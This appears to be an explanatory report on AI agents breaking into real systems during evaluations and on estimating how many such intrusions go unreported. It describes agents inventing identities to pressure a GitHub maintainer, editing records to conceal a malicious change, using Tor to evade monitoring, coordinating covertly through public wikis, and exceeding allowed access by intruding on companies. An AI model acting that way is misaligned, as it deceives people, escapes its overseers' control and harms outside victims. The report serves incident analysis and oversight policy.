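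Staff found that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI monitored for unusual traffic but had no monitoring designed for the tests themselves, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

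AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of the one agent's campaign. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. OpenAI's agents had started to share resources in a similar way.

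None of the agents escaped the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. AISI says the most serious attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. By that account, the campaign on GitHub was an attempted attack rather than an autonomous intrusion.

AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The behaviour began four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so other testers had little time to act on the warning. AISI has also begun to look for older cases. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

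### Meta and the shared test environment

Less is known about an intrusion by one of Meta's models. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that Meta had confirmed the incident, and credited the news site The Information with the first report. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta's chief executive the next day, says Meta disclosed the intrusion on 5 August. It is therefore unclear whether Meta volunteered the information or confirmed it after reporters had found out.

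Meta said in a statement carried by Shepparton News that Irregular had misconfigured a test and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the company's internal systems.

Irregular said this was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic had told Irregular about it on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery at Meta as well. When a testing firm serves several developers, one mistake can affect them all, but the firm can also warn all of them once somebody finds it.

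Meta's description suggests an autonomous intrusion, but the evidence is much thinner than for the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts. It is unclear from these early accounts when the breach happened or how long it went unnoticed. Blunt Rochester raised concerns about whether Meta can detect abnormal behaviour by its models in real time.

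### A theft hidden by heavy use

METR also missed an intrusion for weeks, this one by outside attackers rather than an agent in a test. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine. The web application that controlled them was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-written code silently turned that check off. METR (2026) suspects that an attacker found the site by searching newly registered web addresses for AI tools.

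The attacker got one of the agents to reveal its key for a model developer's service. The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information. But the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR lost no money directly because the developer had supplied the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

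The extra use of the stolen key would have stood out at most organisations of METR's size. But METR regularly runs large evaluations, and its staff were used to error messages about usage limits, many of which did not reflect heavy use. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard when requests were hitting those limits. Nobody received a bill, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Staff discovered the theft only after they realised that the extra use did not belong to any evaluation.

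In May, METR learned from a tip-off about a different campaign, in which attackers relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems. Around the same time, an independent researcher told METR about a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The attackers had tried the affected service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. By the end of August, METR had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

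### What led to the discoveries

| Case | What revealed it | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | AI-assisted monitoring | Under two and a half days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Nine days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly three months for the earliest |
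| Anthropic's fourth incident | Collection of records for METR | About seven months |
| AISI's tests | Unusual traffic through Tor | Three days |
| Meta's incident | Probably Anthropic's warning to Irregular | Unclear |
| METR's stolen key | Usage that matched no evaluation | About three weeks |

Most of the AI developers' discoveries depended on information from somebody else. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and Meta probably learned of its incident because of that search. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing to let outsiders examine the others.

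OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had never published anything. It mattered more that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and could match OpenAI's evidence with its own.

Hugging Face and AISI found their cases within days through security monitoring, without being told by anyone outside. Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents taking thousands of actions, and AISI's agent used a network associated with hiding. Claude's intrusions were less conspicuous because each run involved a single agent that relied on simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. That may be why the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed them.

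At OpenAI and METR, the warning signs were visible but resembled each organisation's normal work. METR's staff expected heavy use of AI models. OpenAI's responders correctly attributed the suspicious scanning to a hacking test but mistakenly let the test continue.

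## How many autonomous intrusions go unreported

Every known case became public because somebody noticed it and reported it. Nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed or unreported, but it is possible to work out at which stages cases are missed and how much each stage affects the total.

### Four stages between an intrusion and a published case

An intrusion can stay out of the public record in four ways. The victim may never detect it, or may detect it without recognising that an AI agent was responsible. A victim that does recognise an agent may tell nobody outside the company, or may tell a regulator, the police or a security firm in a report that stays private.

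The number of published cases is therefore the true number multiplied by four probabilities:

published cases = true number × P(detected) × P(recognised) × P(reported) × P(made public)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose agents carried out 1,000 intrusions in a year, and victims detected half of them, recognised an agent in a fifth of those, and reported half of the cases they recognised. If 40 percent of the reports became public, the public would hear of 20 intrusions (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4).

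Those numbers are invented, and so are the two alternatives to them in this table. All three rows produce the same 20 published cases.

| Invented scenario | Detected | Recognised | Reported | Made public | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90 percent | 80 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent | About 39 |
| Middle | 50 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 1,000 |
| Pessimistic | 20 percent | 5 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent | About 33,000 |

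Halving any one of the probabilities doubles the estimated number of intrusions, so moderately lower probabilities at every stage produce a much higher estimate. A count of published cases is nearly useless as an estimate without evidence about all four stages.

A single set of probabilities also hides differences between cases. The same 20 published cases could come from 30 conspicuous intrusions, each with a 60 percent chance of publication, which would supply 18, and 970 quiet ones, each with a 0.2 percent chance, which would supply about two. Anyone studying only the published cases would then wrongly conclude that most intrusions by agents are conspicuous.

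An intrusion can also become public because the model's developer discloses it. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their models did, so they could report an intrusion that the victim had missed. To do this, a developer has to keep the records, search them, understand what they contain and tell somebody. If a case had a 2 percent chance of becoming public through the victim, as in the middle scenario, and an independent 30 percent chance of becoming public through the developer, its overall chance would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.70), or about 31 percent. But a developer has no such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on machines the developer cannot see.

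The formula also assumes that every published case is genuine. Early reports treated hackerbot-claw as autonomous based on its own profile, and mistakes like that inflate the published count.

### Evidence on detection and recognition

Detection is the stage with the best data, although the data cover all intrusions, not just autonomous ones. *M-Trends 2025* reports that in Mandiant's 2024 investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. In 57 percent of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else, sometimes through the attacker's ransom note. Mandiant could only measure intrusions that someone eventually detected, so these figures are not direct evidence about undetected ones.

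Agents in tests may be harder to notice than ordinary criminals, because they do not demand a ransom or sell what they take. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

The best example of activity that was noticed but not recognized as the work of AI agents comes from a little-used German wiki for software developers. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), AI agents began posting links there on 24 May 2026 to help one another with a timed web-research task. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. The agents later made about 13,000 edits in one week of June. Outside researchers publicly identified them as OpenAI's agents on 4 September, three months after the moderator first saw the posts.

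*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune, says that activity like that on the wiki did not amount to hacking, so the wiki case should not be counted as an intrusion. But a company could just as easily mistake an agent with a stolen password for a human thief.

The researchers found the wiki by considering which kinds of public website an agent with restricted web access could still write to, then searching those. Others extended the search within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the original agents had used. By 10 September, his group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites.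 Much of this activity was unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents had collected other people's access keys and used them to query an FBI website of crime statistics. One key had come from an obscure page on GitHub. Some of the queries, including a user's key, ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. The statistics were already public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not break into a private database. It is debatable whether this counts as unauthorised access, and the true number of intrusions depends a good deal on whether one counts such minor cases.

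Volunteers who search public websites cannot search a company's cloud logs, so their success is weak evidence of how many agents an outsider could find inside private systems.

Decoy servers offer another way to recognize AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, described servers that gave visitors instructions a language model would be likely to follow and timed the replies. In about three months, the servers recorded about 8 million attack attempts and only eight possible AI agents. The trial was over by early 2025, when agents were much less capable, so the low count is weaker evidence that agents are rare today. The trial would also have missed any agent that ignored the instructions.

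### Evidence on reporting and publication

The FBI spent about seven months secretly inside the servers of the ransomware group Hive and could see whom the group had attacked. When the operation was announced in January 2023, the FBI's director said that only about 20 percent of the victims had gone to law enforcement. These victims almost certainly noticed the attacks, so the figure shows how often victims report attacks they know about. Companies hit by an AI agent might be more willing to report, because losing to something new is less embarrassing, or less willing if nothing obvious is missing.

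*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. Internet access was open by mistake, and the fictional target shared a name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them to get into protected systems. It stopped after identifying the companies as real.

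Irregular says it told the relevant developers about the intrusions in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but confirmed the intrusions publicly only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Google's position that the intrusions did not require public disclosure. Without the Journal's report, only Google, Irregular and the victims might have known about the three autonomous intrusions.

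OpenAI's handling of the German wiki incident is more contested. Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet, and that some staff, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but the denial does not address the claims about other staff or the weeks of silence. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was already on public websites. According to Axios, by 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident and was promising a framework for disclosing similar events.

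Incident databases cannot show how many intrusions go unreported, because they mostly collect what has already appeared in the press. They can also mislead about timing. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, is dated 1 September, but the events took place between April and July. A chart of the growth of AI intrusions based on such entries would partly show when companies issued statements.

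Confidential reviews can uncover more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about agents they were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The figure indicates how much misbehaviour developers had on record two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is not a count of break-ins at other companies.

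The design of that review also allowed unfavorable findings to go unpublished. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and could have non-public details removed. METR acknowledges that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Which developers have searched their records

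In July, Anthropic encouraged other AI developers to review their tests as it had done. Google and Meta later disclosed cases from Irregular's faulty environment, but Irregular had told developers about the fault, so these disclosures don't show that either company searched its own records for other cases.

EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reports that the same environment was involved in a separate incident with OpenAI models, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. One fault at one supplier therefore accounts for a large share of the known cases from tests. The fault may also have led to duplicate cases. Google's and Anthropic's models each attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and Claude found accounts there that another AI had probably created. If both developers used the same exercise, one company could appear in both counts.

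Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, also had an agent leave its containment. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, notes that Irregular was not involved in that incident or in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios's *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) cites security specialists who said agents had been going beyond their test environments for some time and were surprised that AI developers were only now running into this. Their remarks suggest that earlier cases exist, though an agent can go beyond a test environment without breaking into somebody else's system.

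Even after searching 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found further incidents in its records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that the company disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US government form. When that failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October.

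Neither event was an intrusion into a protected system, so neither contradicts the search, which found no other case as serious as the four break-ins. But Anthropic published that result in September, before it detected the false tip. The search either did not cover that test, excluded the tip as less serious, or missed it.

In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic which periods, models and types of test the first search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's discovery of the January case showed that they were not.

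### Estimating a total from two searches

Biologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If the second catch includes a third of the marked fish, it probably includes about a third of all the fish. This is capture-recapture, and it works for any two searches of the same population:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

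Suppose two teams search a company's logs separately. One finds 30 intrusions, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 different intrusions, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents. Its later, much larger search found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents are left to find.

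The formula gives that reassuring answer whenever the second search finds everything the first one did, no matter how many cases both missed. The answer is informative only if the searches are independent, meaning that a case found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Anthropic's searches were not independent, because both relied on AI to find or read the transcripts, and a transcript that misled the AI in the first search could have misled the AI in the second in the same way. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it reported the results of the larger search.

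The method also assumes that each search had some chance of finding each case. The first search could not have found the January incident, because it never examined that set of transcripts. A set that neither search examined would not affect the estimate.

The larger search can instead be tested against the four known incidents, all of which it found. A search that catches 70 percent of cases would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and one that catches half would do so about 6 percent of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but it is consistent with one that misses 30 percent of cases. This calculation also assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones, when they are probably harder to find.

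Lists from victims and developers would make a better pair, because they depend on different people and different evidence. Developers have disclosed that their models broke into roughly nine organisations during tests, assuming no duplicates: Hugging Face, four in Anthropic's incidents, three in Google's and one in Meta's. Hugging Face is the only victim that reported such an intrusion first. The victims' list therefore has one case, which is also on the developers' list, so the estimated total is 9 × 1 ÷ 1 = 9. If one more victim reported an intrusion that no developer had disclosed, the estimate would double to 18, so it is of little use.

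None of these searches covers other organisations' logs. Anthropic's two scans can at best count the intrusions in Anthropic's own records, and they provide no information about attackers who use Claude through ordinary accounts or run another company's model.

### Duties to report

Laws could raise the chances that a known intrusion gets reported, but they do much less to help detect one. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and finding out can be very expensive.

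The main rules in December 2026 are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, general data-breach laws, and new practices from US federal agencies. The table describes the state and EU laws as enacted.

| Rule | Status | Time limit | Intrusion during internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Usually not covered |
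| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Usually not covered |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | Doubtful for unreleased models |
| Breach laws | In force | Varies; 72 hours to the regulator under EU data-protection law | Covered if personal data is involved, but mainly a duty of the victim |
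| US federal practices | Voluntary | None binding | Covered if the agent compromised its operator's controls |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents arguably meet that description, because they escaped their test environment and some tried to falsify the record of their actions. Claude's intrusions probably do not, because the models used a connection that was already open and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

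Even a reportable case could stay private in California, which exempts individual reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York's final text largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter deadline would not make many more intrusions reportable.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It defines these by their results, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so copying a company's credentials would not obviously qualify. The code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not, gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so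 a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an intrusion by an unreleased research model. That argument would be weaker for a model already on the market.

Breach laws mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. If an agent copies a company's user records and the company notices, it may have to tell its regulator and customers. It usually has no such duty for stolen source code or cloud keys, and these laws generally don't require it to say whether the intruder was a person or an agent. The developer of the agent's model may have no duty under these laws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies close that gap with contracts requiring AI suppliers and testing firms to notify them of any incident that starts in the supplier's or testing firm's systems and reaches theirs. That would help a developer's customers, but companies like those Gemini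 broke into may have no contract with the developer.

The federal practices come closest to describing what happened in the summer of 2026. According to Hoefer, the US standards agency NIST published them with the NSA and CISA in October. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaches its operator's limits, even if this affects nobody outside the company. OpenAI's escape clearly fits. Claude's cases are harder to classify, because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access but had not told them which systems were off limits. Intrusions that an attacker orders are ordinary cybersecurity incidents under these definitions.

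The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. The use of Artifactory as a message board by OpenAI's agents in May would have been worth reporting as a near-miss. The practices are still voluntary. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

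Congress had not settled on a reporting law by late November. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on 19 November to promote AI safety legislation, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

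A stricter reporting duty could also make reports less useful. Hoefer notes that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as valuable to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects lawsuits may investigate less thoroughly so that it has less to report.

### A large hidden number or a small one

Many intrusions probably remain hidden. The known cases at Anthropic and Google came from one supplier's mistake, which was discovered only because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company capable of noticing. If Hugging Face had been less alert, or OpenAI had kept quiet, at least eight more intrusions might still be unknown. Other testing firms may have made different mistakes that nobody has looked for.

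Criminal use probably accounts for the larger share of unreported intrusions. Attackers have no reason to disclose anything, and victims often see only that someone logged in with a valid credential. Google found one attacker's system, which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, only because the system's server was open to the internet. ARTEX and similar frameworks let people use agents they could not build themselves, and exposed credentials remain plentiful.

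The number may be smaller because intrusions were rare in the records that developers searched. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, about one in 23,500, and those runs were hacking tests with the usual safeguards turned off. Ordinary work should lead to fewer intrusions. Many agents are also still poor at breaking in. The DeepSeek campaign had three confirmed successes among more than 460 targets, and those came from manual work.

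Publicity works in the same direction, because security firms gain attention from announcing AI attacks. When a victim hires one of these firms, a suspected AI case may be more likely to be published than an ordinary theft. Some of the published cases are also doubtful. If half of all published cases did not involve autonomous agents, the estimate of unreported intrusions would halve too.

The two arguments mostly concern different populations. For intrusions during tests at the few large developers that have searched their records, the unreported number is probably modest, perhaps a few times the known one, because the records exist and several groups are now looking. For intrusions by attackers using agents, the unreported number is probably many times the published one, because investigators struggle to recognise agents even in cases they study closely, and most companies don't look that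 closely. Neither estimate is based on a measurement, and the second could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Calls for independent investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators should establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

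The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data for similar incidents, which would help show how many went unreported. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

METR's (2026) work at OpenAI fell well short of this because it left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. A review with those limits can explain a known intrusion very well, but it is unlikely to uncover others.

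The agreement with Anthropic is broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would not be enough. At a rate of one intrusion in 23,500 runs, an investigator who read 10,000 of the hacking tests in full would have about a one in three chance of seeing any. A better approach would be to hide realistic, made-up intrusions among the transcripts and measure what share the company's search finds. If it found 90 of 100, the investigator could estimate that it misses about one in ten, at least among intrusions that resemble the planted ones. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to run that test, and so far developers have granted such access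 only by agreement.
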